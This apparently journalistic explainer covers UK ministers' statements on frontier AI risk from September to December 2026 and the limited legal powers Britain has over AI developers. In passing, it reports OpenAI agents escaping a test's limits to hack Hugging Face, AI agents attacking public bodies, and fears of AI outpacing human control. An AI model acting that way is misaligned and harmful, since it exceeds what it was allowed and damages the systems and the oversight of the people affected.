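# The UK AI minister's warning that tech tycoons must not "let rip" with AI

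## What the minister said on 24 October 2026, and who was involved

On 24 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, warned against allowing the heads of technology companies to "let rip" with AI. The same morning the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, announced hundreds of millions of pounds of AI spending. John Healey, who heads the Treasury as Chancellor of the Exchequer, was to include the money in his Budget four days later. It would fund defences against threats that AI makes worse, support for British AI companies and, with a smaller share, research into how AI affects jobs. Narayan was therefore speaking for a government that wanted both to restrain the leading AI companies, most of them American, and to have a British industry that could do more of the work at home.

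Those companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Few firms can afford to make them, partly because they need so much compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests these models and researches their risks, is the British state's main source of independent knowledge about them. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and some commentators still use the old name.

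A Budget is the Chancellor's statement to Parliament of the government's tax and spending plans, normally made once a year. The Treasury tends to announce some of the spending in the days beforehand. TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* treated this as routine a year earlier, when a £100 million scheme to buy chip technology from British AI companies was announced on 20 November as a "teaser". The 2026 package was also a pre-Budget announcement, made on Saturday 24 October ahead of the Budget on Wednesday 28 October. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026), a report for the London business newspaper City AM, put it at more than £600 million. A press release is a natural way to publish spending plans, but it cannot place a legal duty on an AI company.

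### The wording of the warning

The warning reached the public through the Press Association, a news agency whose stories run in papers and on websites across Britain. *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* (Hughes and Lloyd, 2026), carried by the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, opens with the statement that "tech barons" "must not be allowed to 'let rip'" with the technology. The reporters put only "let rip" in quotation marks as the minister's own words. "Barons" is the agency's word, and "tycoons" comes from the headline. "Must not be allowed" is the reporters' paraphrase, and it is the most important part of the sentence because it implies that somebody is in a position to forbid.

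In British usage, to "let rip" is to do something with full force and no restraint. The complaint is about speed and lack of control, and is compatible with enthusiasm about AI. Hughes and Lloyd also reported Narayan's view that the UK had a role in developing and harnessing AI. This fits the position he took three weeks earlier in Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), where he wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

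The rest of Narayan's sentence, and the place where he spoke it, remain unconfirmed. He may have said it in an interview with the BBC podcast *Political Thinking*, which Koopman (2026) wrote up in *AI minister hints at Budget measures as UK weighs tougher tech rules* on Friday 23 October, the day before the agency's story. The interview closely matches the warning in theme. Narayan said that the British public, through its democracy, "has to assert power rather than leave it to the tech bros and oligarchs". Those words are at least as harsh as "barons", so the reporters did not invent the warning's harsh tone, whichever nouns he used in it. But ministers often give interviews on the morning of a big announcement, and he may have used the phrase in one of those instead.

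The fear that Britain will end up as a mere customer of foreign AI can be traced to the Council for Science and Technology, a panel of experts that advises the prime minister and the cabinet. In July, the council wrote to Narayan that the country risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. Koopman (2026) reported the letter in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* on 19 October, five days before the "let rip" story. Narayan was blunter on the podcast, calling Britain "currently totally reliant on other countries for essential bits of technology".

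Narayan used milder words in the official announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which was published on the day of the warning. He said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." By saying "entirely", he conceded that some reliance will continue. He argued that support for British science, advanced chips and AI companies would make the country safer, rebuild its industrial strength and create skilled jobs.

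In his statement in the release, the minister named cyber attacks and biological threats as the dangers and offered British capability as the remedy. He did not warn the companies. He began by praising a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect biological threats. According to the Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, or prepaid use of their models. The news agency's readers therefore saw a minister at odds with the technology barons, while the release described two of the leading companies helping to supply his new laboratory. A government can honestly hold both positions, since it may want a company's product and also want limits on the company, but it then has to bargain with its own suppliers.

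### Narayan's post and the changes of July 2026

Narayan is a former technology investor and the Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, in south Wales. He entered Parliament in 2024. By September 2025 he was minister for AI and online safety, the post he held when Crowther interviewed him for the political magazine *The House* in *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*. Computer Weekly gives his rank as parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest of the three main grades of British minister, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

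Narayan was known as a politician who understood the industry and liked it. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* described "All Hands on Tech", a campaign that combined his interest in technology with his constituency work, and quoted praise from Ed Bithell, head of strategy at the London chip startup Fractile. Bithell knows the field, but his company is also in the sector that Narayan wants the state to back. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* contrasted him with Liz Kendall, who led on online safety and championed a ban on social media for under-16s, and argued that he became better known for AI growth, capability and adoption. That made a warning to the industry less expected from him than from her.

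He had acknowledged AI's downsides, however. Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* reported his view that people were right to worry about their jobs and his call for more investment in British AI firms and data centres. When he took up his present post, he wrote on LinkedIn of "real risks", a phrase Richard Whittle, a professor of AI and public policy, highlighted in the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026).

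Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government at once. He appointed Narayan to the post on 20 July and, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026), closed DSIT on 21 July. A week earlier, the department had opened a call for evidence on whether Britain should hold a position on the sovereignty of its own data. Burnham has since warned that AI could outpace human control, as ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported on 30 November.

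DSIT's work went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a note for business clients by the consultancy Verdantix. Four days after Narayan's appointment, Burnham made Patrick Vallance, until then the science minister, chair of an AI Taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce took over responsibility for AISI.

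Narayan's formal title is Minister of State, the middle of the three ministerial grades, and ministers of that grade do not normally run a department. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to him in September to congratulate him on becoming "Minister for AI attending Cabinet". In British practice, a minister who attends cabinet takes part in its meetings without being a full member, so Verdantix's description of Narayan as the first "Cabinet-level" AI minister needs some care. Onwurah addressed her letter to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department, but Narayan (2026) wrote from the Cabinet Office alone in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, another committee chair.

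The promotion gave him higher rank and a voice at the centre of government, but he lost responsibility for online safety on 20 July, as Dods recorded. In that field, British law already gives a regulator real powers over technology companies. He also does not control government spending, and on the podcast he could only suggest that his talks with Healey might produce something on AI in the Budget. His warning committed him to argue for restraint in cabinet, but any action depends a good deal on Burnham and Healey, and on Parliament if it requires a new law.

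### What restraint and growth would require

To stop a company from letting rip with AI, a government first has to know what the company is doing. Onwurah questioned Narayan about oversight in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She was writing about a July incident in which several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked which reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether they were adequate, and how confident ministers were in the safety tests that developers run before they release a model. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, or whether the government was considering requirements in law.

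Koopman reported that ministers were considering two measures in October that would address part of this: compulsory reporting of serious incidents with autonomous AI systems, and stronger powers to test advanced models before release. Narayan had told Byrne only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". These measures would restrain a company only if someone could require it to change course after it reported an incident or its model failed a test. Most of the companies are American, so British ministers would have to rely for influence on what those companies want from Britain, such as customers, staff, sites for data centres and public contracts.

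Restraint also calls for some distance between the state and the firms. Onwurah's letter raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister and the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. Her concern was ARIA's independence, but the problem extends beyond ARIA because the people who understand frontier AI well enough to advise a government are often people the companies want to hire.

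Growth needs compute, capital, skilled people and customers willing to buy from a young company. The Council for Science and Technology asked the government to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also wanted public services to try out British models while keeping access to the best foreign ones. The most demanding request in its letter was that ministers decide where Britain needs its own capability and where it can accept depending on others. The statement that "we cannot afford to rely entirely" on foreign technology is compatible with almost any decision they could make.

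Some of the people the policy was supposed to please were unimpressed. The Treasury's own entrepreneurship adviser was leaving by 25 October, having accused ministers of treating innovative companies as a "sideshow" (Koopman, 2026, *Healey's startup adviser quits ahead of Budget over 'sideshow' treatment of entrepreneurs*). A day later, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported an industry warning that Britain would become dangerously dependent without a comprehensive sovereign strategy. Technology bosses stand to gain from more support for technology companies, but their complaint about strategy is close to the one the government's scientific advisers made in July.

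Narayan links the two aims through the idea of leverage. On the podcast he said he wanted ministers to build up the state's own capabilities rather than rely only on "the lever of regulation". He argued that Britain would have more influence abroad if it had its own technology. This makes sense, because a country that depends on a supplier has little to threaten it with, and the supplier's government may also intervene. When Narayan gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, the chair reminded him that the United States had recently delayed British access to certain advanced models.

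But the argument treats two kinds of capability as one. Expert testers inside government directly help ministers restrain companies, because ministers cannot judge a company's safety claims without people who can check them. A successful British chip designer or model developer helps only if foreign companies come to need its products, and even then its success would not oblige them to report an incident or hold back a release. If a British firm did reach the frontier, ministers would have to be ready to restrain a company in which the state might own a share.

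## What ministers said about AI risk from September to December 2026

In late September, Narayan doubted that AI threatened humanity's survival, but by 2 December he was telling radio interviewers that the possibility worried him. Burnham's language also hardened. The remedies the two men proposed changed much less.

### The call to "harden and build" defences

Narayan's first statement answered Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 175 million views by the time Fortune reported on it in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10%.

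Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had already written to Burnham and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He asked for a treaty on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world and that it worked closely with industry. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) reported that by 17 September another minister, Louise Haigh, was preparing to urge governments to heed the experts.

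Fortune put Coxon's claim to Narayan at the Labour Party's annual conference in Liverpool and published his answer on 28 September. He replied that ministers had to take people in the labs seriously when they said they were very worried. "You have to harden and build your defenses," he added. "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient." Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, treated the remark about testing as the main news. This was reasonable because AISI is best known for testing, and the Cabinet Office had just offered the institute as its answer to Jones.

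Narayan was most concerned about a lasting rise in cyber attacks, then about AI tools that make biological and chemical weapons easier to produce. He also worried about models that go beyond what people have asked them to do. He was sceptical that any of this threatened human survival, and told Ahmed that the "logical loops" needed to make it an existential question were "quite significant and severe".

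Narayan therefore took Coxon's alarm seriously without accepting his conclusion. Narayan's remedy addressed his own list better than Coxon's warning. A hospital that secures its computers is safer from hackers, whether or not they use AI. But Coxon was talking about what the companies were building, and if he is right, protection has to begin inside the labs. Narayan offered only diplomacy on that point. He said Britain would bring countries together during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and help write the principles he hoped would result.

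### The quarrel over "doomerism"

Three days later Narayan complained to Politics Home that Westminster had too much "doomerism", slang for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe. His complaint did not commit the government to any action. He was probably criticising politicians who drew stronger conclusions from the labs' warnings than he did, since he had just said that the warnings deserved respect. In September a group of MPs had urged Burnham to block superintelligence.

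He had answered those MPs in Liverpool, where he said that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), an article for the campaigning news site openDemocracy, gives his reasons, which were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

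John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how hard and expensive it would be to license enough data. A rich company could pay to overcome that obstacle, so "banned" was the wrong word. The claim also did not address the worry behind the calls for a bill, which was about companies in California more than any project in Britain.

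Breese's larger criticism was that the government wanted to lead the world on AI safety while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. She described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI was already doing. Her examples of present harm included damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to war.

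The criticism is more convincing about rules than about risks. Narayan had named his priorities ten days earlier, with cyber attacks first, but had not attached a new legal duty to any of them. The two kinds of risk overlap more than the criticism implies. Breese also cited reports that AI agents from American labs had carried out cyber attacks on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Those attacks did harm at the time, and they are also some of the best evidence that developers cannot fully control what they build. A minister worried about either kind of risk would find a duty to report such incidents useful.

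The government's answer must be inferred from what Narayan said before and after the article. In Liverpool he had argued that existing obstacles dealt with the most extreme case and that a new law needed a purpose. On 12 October, four days after Breese published the article, he explained his position more fully in a speech at Imperial College London.

### The speech at Imperial College

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, cited recent "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees as a reason for the government to take warnings extremely seriously. He spoke of crossing the threshold into an "age of super intelligence". Two weeks earlier, he had told an audience in Liverpool that Britain had almost outlawed superintelligence. He said the government would protect the public by using "every power at our disposal" and would "legislate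 wherever necessary".

His promise of a law wherever one is necessary is compatible with his remark about bills, though it sounds like a reversal. He still has to decide when a law is necessary, and the promise doesn't specify what would make it so, such as a failed safety test or a serious accident. Narayan also said that he would not rely on law alone. He wanted the state to have enough expertise to enforce its rules, and gave the factory inspectors of 1833 as an example.

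The laws and decisions he listed with pride dealt with existing online harms. They included action against using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and the announcement of a social media ban for under-16s. He was working with Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State, to address new harms of this sort. None of these measures limits how powerful a model a company may build or what it must do before releasing one. Ministers had legislated against present harms but were relying on testing, cyber defence and diplomacy for the dangers of frontier AI, which comes close to an answer to Breese.

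Narayan based his case for diplomacy on the growing ability of openly distributed models, which he said made it "impossible to be an isolated island". When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves), anyone can download a copy and run it on their own machines. Although a British regulator could fine a company in London, it could not recall copies held on servers abroad, and an attacker could use one of them to attack a British hospital.

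This is right about open models, and it weakens his Liverpool argument, because banning training in Britain does little to protect a country that any foreign model can reach. It explains less about the most capable American models, whose makers mostly keep the weights private and sell access through their own servers. A government can at least try to set conditions on what those companies sell to its residents. Some of the difficulty in those cases is political, as ministers admitted in December.

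Narayan said in the speech that Burnham had made AI a "central focus" of Britain's G20 presidency. Burnham had already promised at the Labour conference to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a new global code. He had also told the UN General Assembly in September that the frontier labs were a "multiplier of risk" and that Britain could act as an honest broker between competing national interests. Narayan also said that AISI would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards and would publish a first list of areas for progress that afternoon. Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* drew attention to a domestic commitment, a National Cyber Action Plan, and to Narayan's warning that autonomous AI systems could have serious consequences. Narayan's "let rip" remark came twelve days after the speech and added no further commitment.

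### Burnham's "line in the sand"

On 30 November Burnham went before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, with a letter from his government's AI Security Institute (2026). The institute had sent it the day before, and he had asked for it to be published. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Self (2026) quoted the letter at length in *Burnham*, a report for the news site Politics.co.uk.

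AISI had measured the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length at first doubled every eight months, or grew almost threefold a year. By February newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, or more than fivefold growth a year, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. These figures are good evidence that AI is becoming a more dangerous hacking tool. They are only indirect evidence about what Burnham called a "dangerous tipping point", which was recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better successors without human involvement.

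A cyber attack the previous week had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. The Prime Minister's Office was more cautious in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where it wrote that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools and that investigations were continuing. ABC News reported that the authorities had not yet established who was responsible.

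Burnham asked other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and to adopt four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
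- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

He hoped that G20 leaders would sign these as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. Meanwhile, AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain would offer other countries the institute's expertise.

At home, Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee, which he would chair, and a review of cyber defences across government. The only legislation he offered was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centres into scope, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would also add a commitment to review whether its own services should come under the rules. The bill's duties fall mainly on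 organisations that might be attacked. Burnham only asked the companies that make the models to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. For now, he was still relying on the voluntary commitments that Onwurah had questioned in the letter Parliament published in September.

The timetable fits badly with the letter, in which De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". A government that accepts this has a reason to act before it is sure, and a compact due a year later is a slow way to act. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also said it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, so he was still claiming Narayan's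 middle ground, although in October Narayan might have called his language doomerism.

The United States is the greater obstacle. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the White House had reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. But politicians from both main American parties have called for laws to regulate the labs. Some of the companies may also be easier to persuade than the president. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and Amodei had proposed his own "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

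### Extinction, and the business secretary's reply

Narayan's interviews of 2 December followed directly from the hearing. In the Press Association story *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, Lynch (2026) wrote that Narayan had "suggested" he was worried about human extinction. 商傳媒's *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Taiwan on his appearances on Times Radio and BBC Radio 4, put it more strongly, describing him as "very worried", though that wording has been through translation.

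In the interviews, Narayan gave the public advice but announced no new policy. He said that he had two bank accounts and that other people should consider the same, in case a cyber attack cut them off from their money. Woollacott (2026), in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*, also reported his assurance that British banks were among the best-protected institutions in the world. 商傳媒 linked his remarks to the danger that AI could break the encryption banks rely on. A second account would help much less in that case than if one bank's systems went down, because both accounts might be exposed.

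His position on extinction had changed, at least in part. His December remarks do not strictly contradict his doubts about "logical loops", since a person can think an outcome unlikely and still be very worried about it. But in September he had used those doubts to steer the conversation back to cyber attacks, and in December he acknowledged the worry without doing so. The AISI letter had given him a reason to think again. The shift in policy was mostly one of emphasis. The G20 plan dates from September, and the cyber plan from October at the latest. Burnham's cabinet committee and his four guardrails were new, but none of the five statements placed a legal duty on a developer of frontier AI.

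Not everyone in government had changed position as he had. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told Sky News that concerns about AI were "hyperbolic". He rejected a pause in development as impossible, partly because the frontier firms are in the United States. He told the BBC that pressing for legal regulation could lead the US government to block "our access to frontier models". On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had said that recursive self-improvement was imminent, but she also opposed legal regulation, saying it would be too slow. She preferred a "moral framework" designed by states and companies together.

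In *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?*, a column for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, Methven (2026) was scathing about both of them. He doubted that companies would loosen their grip on the technology for moral reasons, and he pointed out that British access to the best models was already patchy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, complained to the BBC that no government had realised what was coming in the next few years.

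Reynolds's argument has some force, because Britain depends on American models and the American government has shown that it can delay access to them. But the argument puts a condition on the promise Narayan made at Imperial to legislate wherever necessary. If ministers avoid any law that might lead to Britain losing access, they will keep that promise only as long as Washington does not object.

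## What legal power ministers have over AI companies

In early December 2026, ministers had no legal power to stop a company from training a powerful AI model or to make it delay a release. John Buyers, the lawyer who disputed Narayan's claim that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, said there was "nothing framed specifically at frontier models" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). Many general laws apply to AI companies, and a few carry fines large enough to worry even the richest. But these laws mostly deal with what people do with a model, and regulators usually enforce them after the model has gone on sale.

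Narayan defended this arrangement in February, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned him for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti said Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. He answered that most regulators check compliance after release, and that AISI complemented them by working with developers beforehand. He saw no reason to give AISI a statutory basis, since its access to unreleased models was already unmatched. Ministers may learn through that access that a model is dangerous, but it gives them no authority to act.

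### Existing laws

Narayan's main point was that the law makes no exception for AI. A bank that unfairly refuses loans breaks the same rules whether it uses a neural network or a spreadsheet. The table gives the main laws and the highest penalty under each.

| Law | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | Training or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector rules, such as those on finance and medical devices | AI in a regulated product or service | The sector's own regulator | Varies; the financial regulator can set unlimited fines and withdraw a firm's licence | Use |
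| Online Safety Act 2023 | Failure to deal with illegal content, or to protect children, on a service the Act covers | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; a court can also block the service | Use |
| Intimate images offence, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one, without that person's consent | Police and prosecutors | Six months in prison, a fine, or both | Use |
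| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Breach of a rule set for a company with entrenched market power | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | 10% of worldwide turnover | Mainly use |
| Data protection law | Unlawful handling of personal data | The data protection regulator | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Both, if the data is personal |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Poor cyber security, or an unreported incident, at an essential service or certain digital companies | Sector regulators | £17 million | Use |

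Sector rules can be strict. A manufacturer must show that a medical device is safe before selling it. A company would therefore need clearance to market a model as a tool for diagnosing cancer, but not to sell the same model as a general assistant.

Nobody seems to know how many such gaps exist. In 2023, a Commons committee asked for a review of where existing regulation fails to cover AI. When Onwurah asked Narayan in February whether the government had completed one, he said he had not seen a single such analysis and could not speak for regulators outside his department.

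He could point to one gap ministers had found in online safety law. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users can see each other's content. A chatbot that talks only to its user and doesn't search the live web can fall outside it. Ministers were asking Parliament, through the Crime and Policing Bill, for a power to bring such chatbots under the Act. Platforms already covered have to look for material that encourages suicide or self-harm, rather than wait for complaints. Ofcom can therefore make a company change what its chatbot does for British users, but the Act doesn't limit how capable the underlying model may be.

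The intimate images offence applies to the person who makes the picture or asks for it, not normally to the company that built the image generator. Ministers have gone further on child sexual abuse material. Narayan said developers would have a distinct criminal liability over models able to create it. This is the nearest British law comes to banning a kind of model, and it would be hard to extend to the dangers Narayan worries about most. Nobody has a legitimate use for a generator of child abuse images, but the people defending a hospital's network want a model that is good at finding software flaws just as much as the attackers do.

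Competition law has already changed how one large company uses AI. Under a rule the CMA imposed on Google, news publishers can now keep their content out of AI features such as search summaries without losing their place in the ordinary results. Google said it would pilot the controls in Britain before offering them worldwide. An opinion piece on LabourList, a news site for Labour supporters, discusses the rule and concludes that firm regulation doesn't drive technology companies away.

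Google has an enormous search business in Britain to protect, and the Competition and Markets Authority's rule concerned one feature of it. A company deciding whether to offer a new model in Britain might calculate differently. The authority's power also depends on a company's market position, so the regulator could not use it against a small developer with a dangerous model.

Data protection law does apply when a developer gathers personal data to train a model. It can also apply to companies abroad. In 2025 a British tribunal ruled that it covered Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet for foreign law enforcement agencies. When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before deployment, Narayan's main example also came from data protection. The 2025 Act sets conditions for letting a machine make certain decisions about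 people. These rules protect privacy and fair treatment, so a developer could follow all of them and still build a powerful hacking tool.

Under the High Court's ruling in the Getty Images case, a developer can train a model abroad and then offer it in Britain without infringing copyright here. This limits the reach of copyright, which Narayan treated as the law that forbids frontier training in Britain. According to Breese's account of the case, Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, a developer of image generators, for copying its pictures during training. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK, and it abandoned that claim. The court rejected a further claim because the model did not store the copyrighted works.

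The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* describes four options that ministers had consulted on, ranging from leaving copyright law unchanged to creating a broad exception for data mining. The choice affects who gets paid for training data, but would have little effect on whether the finished model was safe.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers are most likely to gain power over AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about protecting essential services. It would cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and "critical suppliers" designated by regulators, according to a summary by the law firm Travers Smith, *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. AI was not the bill's main subject at first, but the government has since made two amendments relevant to ministers' power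 over AI companies.

Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that the August amendments would let a senior minister order companies that run essential services in energy, water, transport, health and several digital sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier on national security grounds. The minister could also make them restrict, disable or remove products they already had. Ministers modelled the powers on those they had used against the Chinese company Huawei in mobile networks, but dropped some of the safeguards. They would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, and they could forbid the company that received the order from discussing it.

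On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers might strengthen the bill again. In his written statement (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), he said they were considering how the bill could protect essential services against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance through near-miss reporting.

The clause that followed seems to have been broader than that. Smith (2026) described it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, published in the online magazine UnHerd on 24 October, the day of the "let rip" warning. By her account, the government would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, and it could impose sanctions on those that refused. The legal route would be through the critical suppliers. If an energy company used an AI model, for example, the model's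 developer could come within the bill.

Smith opposes the clause, which gives her some reason to read the power broadly. The word "could" in her account also matters, because a supplier becomes critical only when a regulator designates it. Still, if Parliament keeps the clause in that form, the minister's warning will have some legal backing. The clause also resembles the stronger testing powers that Koopman reported ministers were considering in October.

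Ministers had none of these powers by the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament. Travers Smith pointed out that many of the bill's main provisions will also need further regulations before they take effect. The powers may therefore arrive some time after the Act.

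### Labour's promise of binding rules

In opposition, Labour criticised the Conservatives for falling behind American and European safeguards, and its 2024 manifesto promised a more direct approach, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise weakened almost as soon as the party took office. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but listed no AI bill. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law within the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

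By autumn 2025, Transformer was describing the bill as repeatedly delayed. Kyle said this was because he wanted a more comprehensive package, but some people suspected he was avoiding a quarrel with the Trump administration, which had objected loudly to foreign regulation of American technology companies. Copyright was also a problem. Musicians, writers and other campaigners had held up a separate data bill until June 2025 over the use of their work in training, and an AI bill would have given them another chance to press the issue. The industry expected a consultation within weeks. But in February 2026, Narayan was still telling the human rights committee that the right approach was to rely on existing regimes and close particular gaps as ministers found them.

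In September, Narayan wrote an article for The Times on AI regulation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, had written to him on 16 September about the government's approach to the issue, and seems to have heard that Narayan had circulated a letter on it to the cabinet. Narayan replied on 23 September that he had sent his colleagues no such letter the previous week. He enclosed the Times article instead, saying it "sets out the Government's approach to AI regulation".

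The committee had asked about national policy and received a newspaper column and a promise to meet in October. The letter committed Narayan to very little. Ministers would examine how existing institutions and rules needed to respond as the technology developed, and would keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which could mean passing the law Labour promised in 2024 or doing nothing.

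Within days he told the Labour conference that he would not pass a bill for its own sake. His statement to Parliament on 12 October listed work on testing, cyber defence, incident response and ways to verify companies' claims, but contained no AI bill. On 6 December the business secretary, Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, as reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Ministers have never published the bill or formally withdrawn the promise of one, though Reynolds came close to withdrawing it.

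His remarks are somewhat at odds with the cyber clause. A discretionary power to make a critical supplier test its model is narrower than a duty on every developer to submit to tests, so a government can support the power and still oppose the duty. But the companies might dislike both measures, and Reynolds's worry about access applies to both.

Other parliamentarians have tried to fill the gap in the law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2023 and again in 2025 to create an AI authority. Lawmakers have also tried to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One supporter argued that a country could not be "truly sovereign" if it allowed such a threat to its security. Bills from outside the government rarely become law without its help, and ministers have shown no sign of offering any.

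### If testers find an American model dangerous

Suppose an American company gives AISI early access to a new model, and the testers conclude that it could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. The company disagrees and plans to release the model in two weeks.

At this stage ministers can only make requests. AISI can give the company its findings and suggest better safeguards or a delay. Burnham can telephone the chief executive and ask the American government to press the company too. If these requests fail, the company can lawfully release the model, because a model's ability to help a hacker does not in itself break any of the laws in the table.

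After the release, regulators can compel the company to act only if it breaks a rule in their field. Ofcom could step in if the model produced illegal content on a service that the Online Safety Act covers. The data protection regulator could investigate how the company used personal data. Ministers could stop government departments from buying the model, and the police could prosecute someone who used it to attack the hospital. The company might lose money and customers as a result, but the model would still be on sale with the same hacking ability.

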